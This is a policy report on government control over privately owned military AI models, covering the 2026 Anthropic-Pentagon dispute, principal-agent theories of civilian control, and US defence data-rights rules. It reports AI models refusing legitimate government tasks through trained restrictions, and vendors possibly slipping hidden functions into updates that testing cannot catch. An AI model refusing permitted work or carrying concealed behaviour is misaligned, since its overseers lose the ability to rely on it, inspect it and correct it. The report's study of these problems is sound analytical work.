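# Keeping government command over military AI when firms own the models

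## What a government buys when it buys military AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use to search surveillance data, summarise intelligence, plan operations, defend networks or guide weapons. One recent kind is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a request. Private firms build and own the leading models, and armed forces pay to use them. A government can therefore hold full legal authority over an operation and still depend on a company for software that the operation needs. How much it depends on the company is mostly determined by details such as which firm holds which files and what the contract allows.

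The US government's dependence on private firms for military technology is older than AI. Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons during the Second World War. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing more of its technology development to contractors, and in the process it gave up much of its own capacity to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Toh and Mullins, who want the government to rebuild that capacity, describe the military as "by and large renting access" to commercial AI.

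*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), describes military AI as typically part of something larger. One weapon may contain several AI components, such as one for navigation and another for combining sensor data. A defence ministry may get these components with a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that many systems share.

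A military system built on a language model includes the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and the computers that run them. It also includes a safety stack, meaning the supplier's filters, monitoring and access controls; the platform on which soldiers work; the military's own data; and the staff who keep everything running. These parts usually have different owners. Any firm that provides a model, cloud service or platform is a supplier. A supplier that builds another firm's model into its own platform and sells the result to the government is an integrator.

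### Basic terms

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers, called weights, to bring its output closer to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in files that people can copy, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, making the model open-weight, while others keep them private and sell access.

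Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change part of its behaviour, such as how well it interprets military abbreviations or which kinds of request it refuses. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, anyone who wants to do it needs either a copy of the weights or help from someone who has one.

A licence lets an army run a model for certain purposes over a certain period, while the supplier keeps ownership. The wording of the licence determines whether the army may also copy the software, alter it or show it to a competing firm. US defence contracts sort such permissions into categories of data rights. AI suppliers commonly add a usage policy with written rules on what customers may do with the model.

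A classified network is a computer network that a government keeps separate from the public internet and reserves for secret information. Its users need a security clearance, and software needs official approval to run there. Anthropic makes a version of its Claude models, called Claude Gov, for these networks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the product, who said it can be used on systems classified as high as top secret.

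### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That figure is a ceiling and doesn't show how much the Pentagon has paid. The office wanted the firms to help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with software tools instead of answering one question. It said it would draw on the companies' technology and talent, and it announced no transfer of model weights. It also said language models were already reaching military users through an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage and through several data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. So the Pentagon was dealing directly with the developers while many of its users reached the models through other firms' products.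 Claude had been in federal contracting since 2024, a year before Anthropic's first direct Pentagon contract, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### One request, from the analyst to the model and back

Much of the public detail about these arrangements comes from lawsuits that Anthropic brought in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded the company's products because of a conflict over use limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the technical facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in enough detail to follow a request through most of the stack.

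An analyst at a military headquarters might want to know whether the trucks at a certain depot this week fit a pattern in last month's reports. The analyst and the exact route of the query are invented, but Claude Gov and the Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use in targeting, are real. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis among Claude's uses at the Pentagon.

The analyst types the question at a government workstation on a classified network. The government decides who may log on, what each person may see and what counts as a proper task. Up to this point, a commander can change anything with an order.

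The question then goes to the platform. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir, a data analytics company, owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, even though taxpayers funded its development. In a typical design, the platform looks up relevant records, adds standing instructions, and sends everything to the language model as a prompt. Whoever writes the platform's code and those instructions has considerable influence over the answer. Military staff may be able to adjust settings, but only the platform's owner can change the underlying code, unless the licence provides otherwise.

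The records come from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. The government has the strongest claim to the records its own sensors collected. But the platform stores the records together with the tools that turn them into recommendations, so a government that owns every record may still need the integrator's software to make sense of them.

The purchase also includes safeguards. In the commercial version of Claude, these check activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard is much more limited. It records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

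The prompt now reaches the computers that run the weights. A cloud company may own these computers; Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists Amazon's and Google's cloud services among the ways agencies can get Claude. Anthropic owns the model, but its part in the deployment ends once it has provided the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that after that point the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the prompts. The deployed model is static, meaning it does not change by itself. These findings call for some caution because they rest largely on a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, but the government offered nothing to rebut the declaration and relied on part of it in its own argument.

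Anthropic still has some say in what happens to the analyst's question, because training fixed many of the model's habits long before the question arrived. A model can refuse a request with nobody at the company watching. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a majority of the D.C. Circuit judges gave this point great weight. They wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users.

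The two courts reached opposite results under different statutes, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing in the appeals case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They disagree less on the technical question than it seems. Judge Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model or enforce its usage policy by technical means, while the appeals judges were concerned with what the company had built into the model beforehand. These can both be true of the same model. It is harder to say how often Claude Gov refuses legitimate military work, because the refusals Judge Lin discussed took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model.

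Finally, the answer travels back through the platform to the analyst, who has to judge whether it is any good. People from several organisations keep this loop running. To upgrade a model, Anthropic trains a complete replacement, because it cannot patch the old one as a firm would patch ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before it goes into use. The supplier's influence is therefore greatest when a new version arrives. By the summer of 2026 the government's lawyers had more or less adopted this view. They told the court that the Pentagon's real concern was a "poisoned" update rather than real-time access.

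### Legal command and practical control

Legal command is the authority to give orders. In the United States it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the armed forces, and no supplier in the 2026 conflict claimed a share of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations after it refused to drop two contract limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

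Both men could be describing the same facts. Anthropic could not countermand an order, but it could decline to supply a tool for carrying one out. The appeals court majority held that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The word "veto" seems too strong for a limit that the company could not enforce by technical means. Thayer (2026) presents a better version of the government's complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing for the America First Policy Institute that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know beforehand that it will work, and legal authority over the troops does not provide that assurance.

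In such a case, the commander lacks practical control, which is the state's actual ability to use a system as it lawfully orders, inspect it, change it and replace it. Each of these abilities can serve as a test of control, and a state can pass some tests while failing others.

A contract, the model's training, or the limits of its ability can each prevent a state from using a military AI system as it lawfully orders. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out the two disputed uses, and that limit was "purely contractual". A trained refusal takes effect whatever the contract says. Anthropic also held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If that is right, no contract term would have given the Pentagon a reliable autonomous weapon. Users may find it hard to tell whether a model has failed because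 of a rule or because it cannot do the task.

**Can the state inspect the models?** The Pentagon's evaluators and the cloud firms give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare the results with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. They show only how the model behaves on the prompts that testers thought to try. Reading the weights would not fill this gap, since nobody can yet work out from them everything that a model will do. The problem is not limited to one company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, but they list obstacles including commercial secrecy and a shortage of officials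 with the technical knowledge to question a claim.

**Can the state change it?** So far the supplier has made the changes. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic advertises models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Intelligence agencies presumably wanted this, and they got it by asking. The health agency's trouble with refusals also ended after Anthropic worked with its partners and the government on a fix. The state could fine-tune an open-weight model itself if it employed engineers who can do that work.

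**Can the state replace the supplier?** Nobody disputed the Pentagon's legal right to choose another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move its work off Claude. Switching may be harder in practice. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and in October 2026 Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether it had found an adequate substitute. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems, because a court order had suspended part of the exclusion since the spring. Admitting a new supplier also takes time, as Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top secret facility clearance.

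A choice that helps with one test can hurt on another. A static copy of a model on a classified network keeps working if the supplier suddenly changes its mind about providing it, but any faults remain until the supplier delivers a new copy. If the military instead used a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could improve it within hours but could also withdraw it just as fast.

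## Theories of civilian control applied to suppliers

Elected politicians command armed forces that know more about war than they do and also hold the weapons. Political scientists have tried to explain how this works since the 1950s. Their theories are a reasonable place to start with AI suppliers, which also know more about their product than the officials who pay for it. Economists developed the theory of incomplete contracts with firms in mind, and it covers some problems that the theories about soldiers miss.

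### Autonomy in return for obedience

The political scientist Samuel Huntington set out the best-known theory of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He favoured "objective control", in which politicians leave officers alone within their own field, while officers keep out of politics and obey. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, he wanted the military to handle operations and tactics, and civilians to decide policy and grand strategy. Under "subjective control", civilians draw the military into politics. Huntington expected this to make armed forces worse at fighting, according to Sulmasy and Yoo's *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (2007).

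*Agency Theory*, an article about African armed forces, suggests that Huntington's argument may be circular. He explains officers' obedience by their professionalism, but he also defines a professional officer as one who obeys. The argument is not circular if officers obey in exchange for autonomy. Objective control is then a bargain, and a government could offer a firm the same bargain by leaving the engineering to the firm and keeping policy for itself.

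A language model mixes engineering with policy, because training it to refuse some requests is a technical choice that also determines what some government users can do. Huntington's distinction between operations and grand strategy doesn't help much with this problem.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought that war and peace were becoming harder to tell apart and that armies were turning into "constabulary forces". In his view, officers therefore had to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served. He also described how dependence on technology limits a military professional's autonomy, so his work is closer to the subject of this report than Huntington's.

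A government that followed Janowitz would look for suppliers whose owners and staff share its aims. This probably helps, but a firm can change owners, and it can share a government's general aims while objecting to a particular use, as Anthropic did. A government also cannot count on a foreign threat to bring firms into line. Huntington expected the Cold War to strain relations between soldiers and politicians unless American society became more conservative, but Sulmasy and Yoo find that friction was fairly muted during the Cold War and grew after it ended.

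### Feaver's inequality

Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), complained that neither Huntington nor Janowitz explained how civilians control the military from day to day. He borrowed the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, whose interests differ and whose effort is hard to see. In Feaver's version, civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and the military chooses whether to "work" or "shirk". An officer shirks when he pursues something other than what the civilians want, even if he is very busy doing it.

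Sulmasy and Yoo write that officers can resist civilian control without refusing an order by leaking information, carrying out instructions slowly, or exaggerating the troops and time an operation needs. A supplier could likewise delay an unwelcome change or exaggerate its cost. *Agency Theory* compares the military adviser to a car mechanic, who knows what the car needs and also profits from the repair, and the comparison fits a software firm at least as well.

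Feaver's condition for obedience has four quantities. Let *d* be the chance that civilians detect shirking, *p* the chance that they punish it once they have detected it, *c* the cost of the punishment to the agent, and *g* what the agent gains by shirking instead of working. The agent works if

*d × p × c > g*

Most principal-agent models assume that punishment is certain, so *p* is always 1. Feaver dropped that assumption because civilians often hesitate to punish soldiers. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, study two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. Harry Truman fired Douglas MacArthur over his conduct in the Korean War. Colin Powell helped to defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and kept his post. Sulmasy and Yoo attribute Powell's escape from punishment to Clinton's political weakness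 on military matters.

The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. They show how the condition works for an officer and for the supplier of a closed model, one whose internals the government cannot examine.

| Case | *d* | *p* | *c* | *d × p × c* | *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer under a strong president | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Works |
| Officer under a weak president | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 3 | 10 | Shirks |
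| Supplier of a closed model, no substitute | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 4 | 10 | Shirks |
| Same supplier, after better testing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | 10 | Works |
| Same supplier, once a substitute is ready | 0.2 | 0.6 | 100 | 12 | 10 | Works |

The supplier has twice as much to lose as the officer, but it still shirks because officials have trouble seeing what it does and hesitate to act on what they see. They hesitate because punishing the supplier also hurts the state. Suppose that excluding the supplier would be worth 30 to the state, mostly as a warning to other firms, but the state would lose capability worth 40. A threat to exclude the firm is then hard to believe. By contrast, the state usually loses little when a president fires a general, because a deputy can take over the same day.

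Most of Feaver's monitoring methods have counterparts in buying software. Civilians can limit what they delegate, for example by using a model for summaries but not for targeting. They can screen agents beforehand, as the government did when it vetted Anthropic for 18 months. They can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists and rival military services who have their own reasons to complain. A supplier's competitors would readily fill this role. Civilians can also use "police patrols", which are regular audits and inspections, though these are harder with a closed model because inspectors can test it only from the outside. As a last resort, civilians can take the task back if someone in government still knows how to do it.

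Soldiers don't share in profits, so Feaver suggests that civilians reward good behaviour with less intrusive monitoring. This might appeal to AI firms too, since an audit can expose trade secrets. But friction may persist even when monitoring improves. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that as new technology lets civilians see more, and officers feel they are losing autonomy, the two sides bargain more over the resources that a president commits to a crisis. A supplier that can no longer hide its choices may likewise insist on settling them in the contract.

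The 2026 conflict fits the inequality only loosely. Anthropic refused openly, so *d* was 1. The Pentagon then punished the company although it was unclear whether it had an adequate substitute, which is evidence that dependence on a supplier does not always deter a state from punishing it. Anthropic still did not give in. It may have expected the courts to reduce the punishment, or it may have cared about the two limits for reasons that are hard to express as gains and losses.

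### How firms differ from soldiers

Feaver limited his theory to countries where soldiers see themselves as the civilians' agents and accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that this is too strict, because it matters more whether anyone can impose a penalty. A weak government facing a possible coup might get help from a regional body such as the African Union, which can suspend a member or exclude its officers from joint forces.

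This disagreement matters for suppliers because a firm can accept the government's command and still contest its sanctions, as Anthropic did in 2026. The theory does not really cover such a firm on Feaver's stricter view, but it does on the article's view, as long as the government has a penalty that courts will uphold.

Firms can also leave by declining the next contract, and the military then loses the engineers who know how to retrain the firm's model. An officer's resignation is less disruptive because the weapons, the plans and the other officers in the chain remain. If the military already has its own copies of the model, the effects of a firm's departure might be slow to appear, but nobody in government could easily make the next version.

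Feaver's list of punishments includes budget cuts, dismissal, public rebukes and trial under military law. A government can cut a firm's contract, drop the firm or criticise it in public. US military law can apply to some civilians who accompany forces in the field during a war, but not to companies. The state must instead use contract law, procurement rules and any special powers its legislature has granted.

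**Shareholders and other customers.** Directors answer to shareholders, who may want more military business or less. A firm that sells mostly to civilians loses a smaller share of its income when the Pentagon drops it, which lowers *c*. It must also consider what its other customers and its staff will think. But a firm with many customers can spread the cost of a good model across all of them, so the military gets a better product than it could afford alone. Governments chose commercial AI partly for this reason, but doing so also gave them less leverage over the supplier.

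Feaver assumes that soldiers care about honour as well as policy and autonomy. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to his theory. Companies have cultures too, but no equivalent of the long military tradition of submitting to civilian orders, so governments must rely more on money to control them. Fahn and Hadjer (2014) study states that hire private military firms, with attention to "relational contracts", which are understandings that no court enforces but both sides keep because they want future business. The expectation of another contract may discipline a supplier more than any clause in the current one, but it has little effect once the firm has decided to leave the market.

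### Avant on private force

Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) examines what happens when states hire companies to do military work. According to Benson's review, it also covers security for international corporations and nongovernmental organisations. The book does not cover software suppliers, but Avant's definitions of control apply well to them.

Avant (2005), in *Private security and the control of force*, finds three dimensions of control in earlier writing. Functional control concerns whether a military can use force effectively to defend the state's interests. Political control concerns who gets to decide on the use of force. Social control concerns whether that use fits wider values, such as democracy, human rights and the law of war.

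A purchase can strengthen one kind of control and weaken another. If a headquarters buys a planning tool that halves the time its staff need to prepare an operation, functional control improves. But if only the supplier can change how the tool ranks options, some political control moves to the firm. If the public cannot find out how the tool treats the risk to civilians, social control also weakens. Optimists and pessimists about private force often disagree because they are considering different kinds of control, and the same seems true of military AI. The Pentagon's complaint in 2026 was mainly about political control, while Anthropic defended its limits partly on functional grounds, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

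### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Ownership matters because a government's contract with a supplier always leaves things out, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract does not cover. Economists call this power residual control rights (Hart, 2017, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*). If a contract could specify everything the government would ever want, it would get the same result from a firm as from a public employee, and ownership would hardly matter.

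*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the idea to public services, mainly prisons. A manager can work on cutting costs, which lowers quality, or on improving quality, and the contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or reward the improvements. A public manager needs the government's permission for either, while a private owner can cut costs without asking but must negotiate to be paid for better quality.

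In an invented example, a cost cut saves a private owner 5, takes 2 in effort and does 4 in damage to the service. The owner makes the cut because it gains 3, but the government loses 4, so together they are worse off by 1. An improvement worth 6 would take the owner 4 in effort, for a joint gain of 2. The owner doesn't make it because the two sides would split the 6 equally in negotiation, leaving the owner with 3 for an effort of 4.

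In general, let *e* be effort on cutting costs and *i* effort on quality, with each unit of effort costing 1. Let *c(e)* be the saving, *b(e)* the damage and *β(i)* the value of the improvement. A prime marks what one more unit of effort adds. (In this model *c* is a saving, unlike the punishment in Feaver's condition.) The manager stops adding effort at these points:

| Arrangement | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
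|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* | *β′(i) = 1* |
| Private owner | *c′(e) = 1* | *½β′(i) = 1* |
| Public employee | *(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1* | *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1* |

The private owner's row omits the damage term *b′*, so private owners cut costs too much. They also improve quality too little, because they keep only half of what an improvement is worth. The symbol *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an idea depends on the employee who had it. If the government can easily replace the employee, *λ* is low and the employee has little reason to develop new ideas. Private provision is therefore cheaper in the model, but its quality may be better or worse.

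Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should usually make weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a buyer can write performance requirements and test against them. They conclude the opposite for foreign policy, because nobody can list in advance what a foreign ministry will have to do. A government that contracted the work out would have to renegotiate, and pay, every time it changed its mind.

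Military AI falls on both sides of this division. A navigation component resembles a weapon, since testers can specify routes, errors and conditions. A general-purpose language model in a headquarters is more like the foreign ministry, because staff will give it tasks that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. A supplier paid a fixed price could switch to a smaller model that is cheaper to run and passes the agreed tests but does worse on rare, important requests.

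Hold-up occurs when one party uses its partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has made investments that it cannot recover elsewhere. Suppose an army has trained its staff on a firm's platform and connected its databases to it. The army now wants a new function that it values at $40 million and that would cost $10 million to build. Competition would push the price towards $10 million if other firms could do the work. But if only the platform's owner may change the code, and the two sides split the $30 million gain equally, the army pays $25 million. An army that expects this may also invest less in the platform from the start.

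The same paper explains why even a loyal private army would worry a government. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but with a private company it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic complicates this argument, since a state can have powers over a firm that no contract gives it. The price model also describes that conflict poorly, since it was about permitted uses. But the foreign policy example does describe how the conflict arose. The government wanted something that its existing terms ruled out, and it needed the supplier's agreement to change them.

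### Inherently governmental functions

US law bars contractors from some work. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy across the government, lists combat and the command of military forces among its examples. The Act's definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice or recommendations.

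Much military AI does this kind of work. Suppose a platform ranks 200 possible targets and shows an officer the top ten. The officer, a federal employee, makes the decision but doesn't see the other 190, so whoever designed the ranking has shaped the choice. The policy letter addresses contractors whose work is so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision, but it gives no way to measure this for software. If an officer approves every recommendation within seconds, nobody can tell from the record of approvals whether the officer is still exercising judgement.

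The rule also concerns who performs a task, and it is unclear whether a supplier performs one when soldiers run its software on a government network. A firm that delivers a static model and has no further role seems to have sold a product. An integrator whose engineers adjust the rankings during an operation is much closer to doing the work itself, though both firms may have influenced the same decision.

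The letter's separate idea of a "critical function" may be more useful here. A critical function is work that an agency needs in order to control its own mission. Contractors may do some of it, but the agency must keep enough capable staff of its own to stay in charge. For military AI, that would mean having people who can test a model and question its supplier, which is a more practical requirement than checking whether a human took the final action.

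### Who the principal is

The government is rarely a single principal, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. In *About Face*, Swain (2014) counts both the president and the congressional committees that control agencies' budgets as principals. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, also includes society's role in overseeing military policy. A supplier signs its contract with an executive department, is paid with money that Congress appropriates, and works on systems that may be used to watch or protect the public.

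An agent can resist its principals more easily when they are divided. Sulmasy and Yoo call this division a relatively unnoticed but effective way for an agent to escape control. They cite Avant's earlier argument that British civilians control their military more firmly because parliamentary government merges the executive and the legislature. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, a reprint of a much older article, Huntington (2012) argues more broadly that the US Constitution now obstructs the civilian control its framers meant to secure.

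Two principals can disagree about whether an agent is shirking. In 2006 senior military lawyers told Congress that the Bush administration's proposed rules for trying terrorist suspects were unjust, because defendants could not see some of the evidence against them. Sulmasy and Yoo discuss this testimony as a problem of civilian control. Yoo had been a lawyer in that administration. A member of Congress who wanted candid advice might call the same testimony good service.

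A supplier could make a similar argument if it told a committee that a department wanted to use its model in a way the committee had not foreseen. This would act as a fire alarm for Congress and leave the decision with elected officials. Refusing to supply the model for that use is a bigger step, and whether a firm may do so when the use is lawful is a separate question. Feaver argued that, in dealing with soldiers, "civilians have the right to be wrong". A company has an even weaker claim than a general to overrule civilian leaders on the public's behalf, since the public neither elected nor appointed its directors. But the executive may not have the final say on what the public wants either, particularly on domestic surveillance, where the legislature sets the limits.

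Principals also change. Swain recounts how the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, became strongly pro-consumer in the 1970s, in line with the congressional subcommittee that oversaw it. New members with pro-business views then joined the subcommittee, and the agency lost part of its budget in 1979. An AI supplier faces the same risk with an added delay, because a model trained to suit one administration will behave the same way under the next until the supplier replaces it.

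## Rights in software, data and model weights under US defence contracts

A US defence contractor normally owns the software it develops, even if public money paid for the work, and the government receives a licence. As the owner, the contractor keeps any rights the contract doesn't give the government. Purchasing regulations provide standard licences so that officials don't have to negotiate each one from scratch. Officials wrote these licences for drawings and source code, and the terms are hard to apply to model weights.

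The standard licences are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's own rules to the general rules for federal purchases. Since 1 February 2026, government contracting officers have had to use replacement text from the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. The Pentagon issued it on 21 January, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. The replacement text applies until the Pentagon withdraws it or adds it to the regulation. Both versions matter because older contracts generally keep their original clauses.

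| Subject | Published clause | Replacement since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical data, noncommercial products | 252.227-7013 | 252.227-7989 |
| Noncommercial software | 252.227-7014 | 252.227-7989 |
| Technical data, commercial products | 252.227-7015 | 252.227-7990 |
| Small business research programmes | 252.227-7018 | 252.227-7993 |
| Commercial software | None | None |

### Who paid for the work

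A contracting officer first has to decide whether a product is commercial. Software is commercial if it was developed or is regularly used for nongovernmental purposes and has been sold, licensed or offered to the public. It stays commercial if it needs only a "minor modification" to suit the government. The government gets whatever rights the supplier's licence grants for commercial software.

For noncommercial products, the licence usually depends on who paid for development. The rules distinguish technical data, such as drawings, test reports and manuals, from computer software, such as programs, source code and algorithms. DFARS's *Rights in Technical Data* (2025) and *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) define the categories below, and the 2026 text keeps them.

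| Licence | When the government gets it | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | It paid for all the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government purpose rights | It and the firm both paid | Do anything inside the government, and share outside it for government purposes only |
| Limited rights | The firm paid for all of it (technical data) | Use, change and copy the data inside the government, with few exceptions for outsiders |
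| Restricted rights | The firm paid for all of it (noncommercial software) | Run the program on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it |
| Specifically negotiated rights | Both sides agree to change a standard licence | Whatever they agree, but never less than limited or restricted rights |

If the Pentagon has unlimited rights in a program, it can give the code to a rival firm to improve. Government purpose rights also allow this, because competitive purchasing is a government purpose, but the rival must accept nondisclosure terms and may not sell the code commercially. These rights normally become unlimited after five years. If the Pentagon has restricted rights, it can bring in outside contractors only for a few jobs, such as fixing defects or responding to "urgent tactical situations", and they may not reverse-engineer the program.

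The accounting rules can affect which licence the government gets. Work paid for from a firm's overheads counts as privately funded, even if the firm recovers some of those overheads through the prices it charges the government. If a firm agrees to write a program for a fixed price of $10 million and spends $13 million, the extra $3 million does not make the project jointly funded. Officials are also supposed to trace the funding for each of the smallest practicable parts of the software, such as a single subroutine, so one program can come with several licences.

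The government gets unlimited rights in some material regardless of who paid to develop it. This includes data needed to install, operate or maintain a product, except detailed manufacturing data. It also includes "form, fit, and function" data, which describe a part well enough for another firm to make a substitute. If a contract specifically orders a test, the government also gets these rights in the test data.

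Small firms get an exception under the Small Business Innovation Research programme and its sister programme for technology transfer. The government gets only limited or restricted rights in most of their work for 20 years, even if it paid for all of it, and permanent government purpose rights after that. The protection also covers later contracts that use other public money to build on the original project. A small AI firm that started in one of these programmes may therefore keep publicly funded software from rivals for a very long time, unless it agrees to a different licence after winning the contract.

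### A licence is useless without a copy

The Pentagon could pay for all of a planning program's development and hold unlimited rights in it, but still be unable to repair it if the contract required the firm to deliver the working program without the source code. The Pentagon's policy is to buy only the data and rights it needs, and to list and price each deliverable separately where practicable. This avoids paying for unused files, but officials have to predict what they will need years later.

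A deferred ordering clause lets the government order software or data that it omitted from the original contract. It can do so until three years after it has accepted everything else under the contract or the contract has ended, whichever is later. The clause covers only material that the firm first created while performing that contract, so it could reach weights tuned for the Pentagon but not the base model that the firm had trained earlier.

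Deferred ordering is also available only if officials put the clause in the contract, and the 2026 rules for commercial purchases do not call for it. In 2024 NDIA, a trade association for defence companies, opposed a proposal to extend deferred ordering to commercial products, calling it an undue burden on commercial firms. The requirement may burden a company that sells the same product to thousands of customers. But without a clause like this, the government has no standard way to get what it should have ordered earlier.

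The best time for the government to seek extra rights is before it awards the contract, while several firms are still competing for the work. Officials cannot require bidders to grant more than the standard licence for privately funded software, but they may consider how each bidder's restrictions would affect the government when they compare offers. After the award, the government can still negotiate for extra rights. Under the rules, it should do so for a repeat purchase only if competition would probably save more than the rights cost. For example, paying $6 million for the right to show code to rivals makes sense if competition would save $10 million. But a supplier that knows about the expected saving can raise its price, which is the hold-up problem again.

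### Restrictive markings and the Boeing case

A supplier that wants to restrict the government's rights must list the affected data and software in its offer. It must then mark what it delivers with an authorised legend, a short notice that identifies the contract and the licence. If the marking is missing, officials presume that the government has unlimited rights, and the supplier has six months to ask for permission to add it. Software that soldiers might use in combat must not pause to display a legend unless the contracting officer has agreed in writing.

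The exact wording of a legend matters, and the 2026 text makes it harder to get right. Its restricted-rights legend cites the old clause 7014, apparently by mistake, even though the document leaves that clause number empty and puts the licence in 7989. A supplier that corrects the citation risks using an unauthorised legend, while one that copies it will cite a clause its contract probably does not contain.

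If the supplier doesn't fix a legend that has the wrong form within 60 days, the government may remove it at the supplier's expense. A supplier may also claim too much in a legend that has the right form, for example by asserting restricted rights in software that the government helped to fund. The contracting officer needs reasonable grounds for doubting such a claim to challenge it, and wanting more rights is not enough. The officer may ask for the supplier's funding records and then send a written challenge. The supplier has 60 days to answer but can get more time. The officer then issues a decision, which the supplier can appeal.

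The government usually has six years to begin challenging a restriction. It must respect the restriction until any appeal ends, unless the head of the agency finds that urgent or compelling circumstances require otherwise. Restrictions on commercial products are harder to challenge, because officials must presume that the firm paid for all the development and must provide evidence that it did not. An AI firm's funding records would have to show which budget paid for each training run, and an outsider would have trouble working that out without the firm's help.

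*Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020) concerned a notice that Boeing put on technical data it delivered to the Air Force for an electronic warfare system on the F-15 fighter. The Air Force had unlimited rights in the data, but Boeing still owned the data. The notice told other companies that they needed permission from Boeing or the government to use the data. The Air Force rejected it because it was not one of the authorised legends, and a contract appeals board agreed.

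The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the board's decision. It held that the list of authorised legends applied only to markings that restrict the government, because the marking rule begins by describing how a contractor may assert restrictions "on the Government's rights". The court also held that a contractor could use other words to warn third parties. It sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether Boeing's notice restricted the Air Force in practice.

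Boeing was reasonably worried that a company receiving unmarked data might assume nobody owns them. The government also had a reasonable concern, because a company that sees a proprietary notice might hesitate to bid for repair work even though the government may lawfully share the data with it. The published clause and its 2026 replacement both keep the wording the court relied on, so the decision probably still applies. The same dispute could arise if the government passes a developer's model weights to a competing integrator.

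### Five ways to buy AI

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, compares five common purchase routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology). She argues that the public debate over Anthropic wrongly treated limits on government use as new. Contractors routinely impose such limits, and the purchase route affects how easily the government can change them.

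In a commercial purchase, the government buys a product on roughly the terms other customers get, starting from the supplier's licence and usage policy. Officials can ask for broader rights, but the supplier may refuse or charge more. Officials cannot require technical information that the supplier does not normally give the public, except for records of changes made at government expense.

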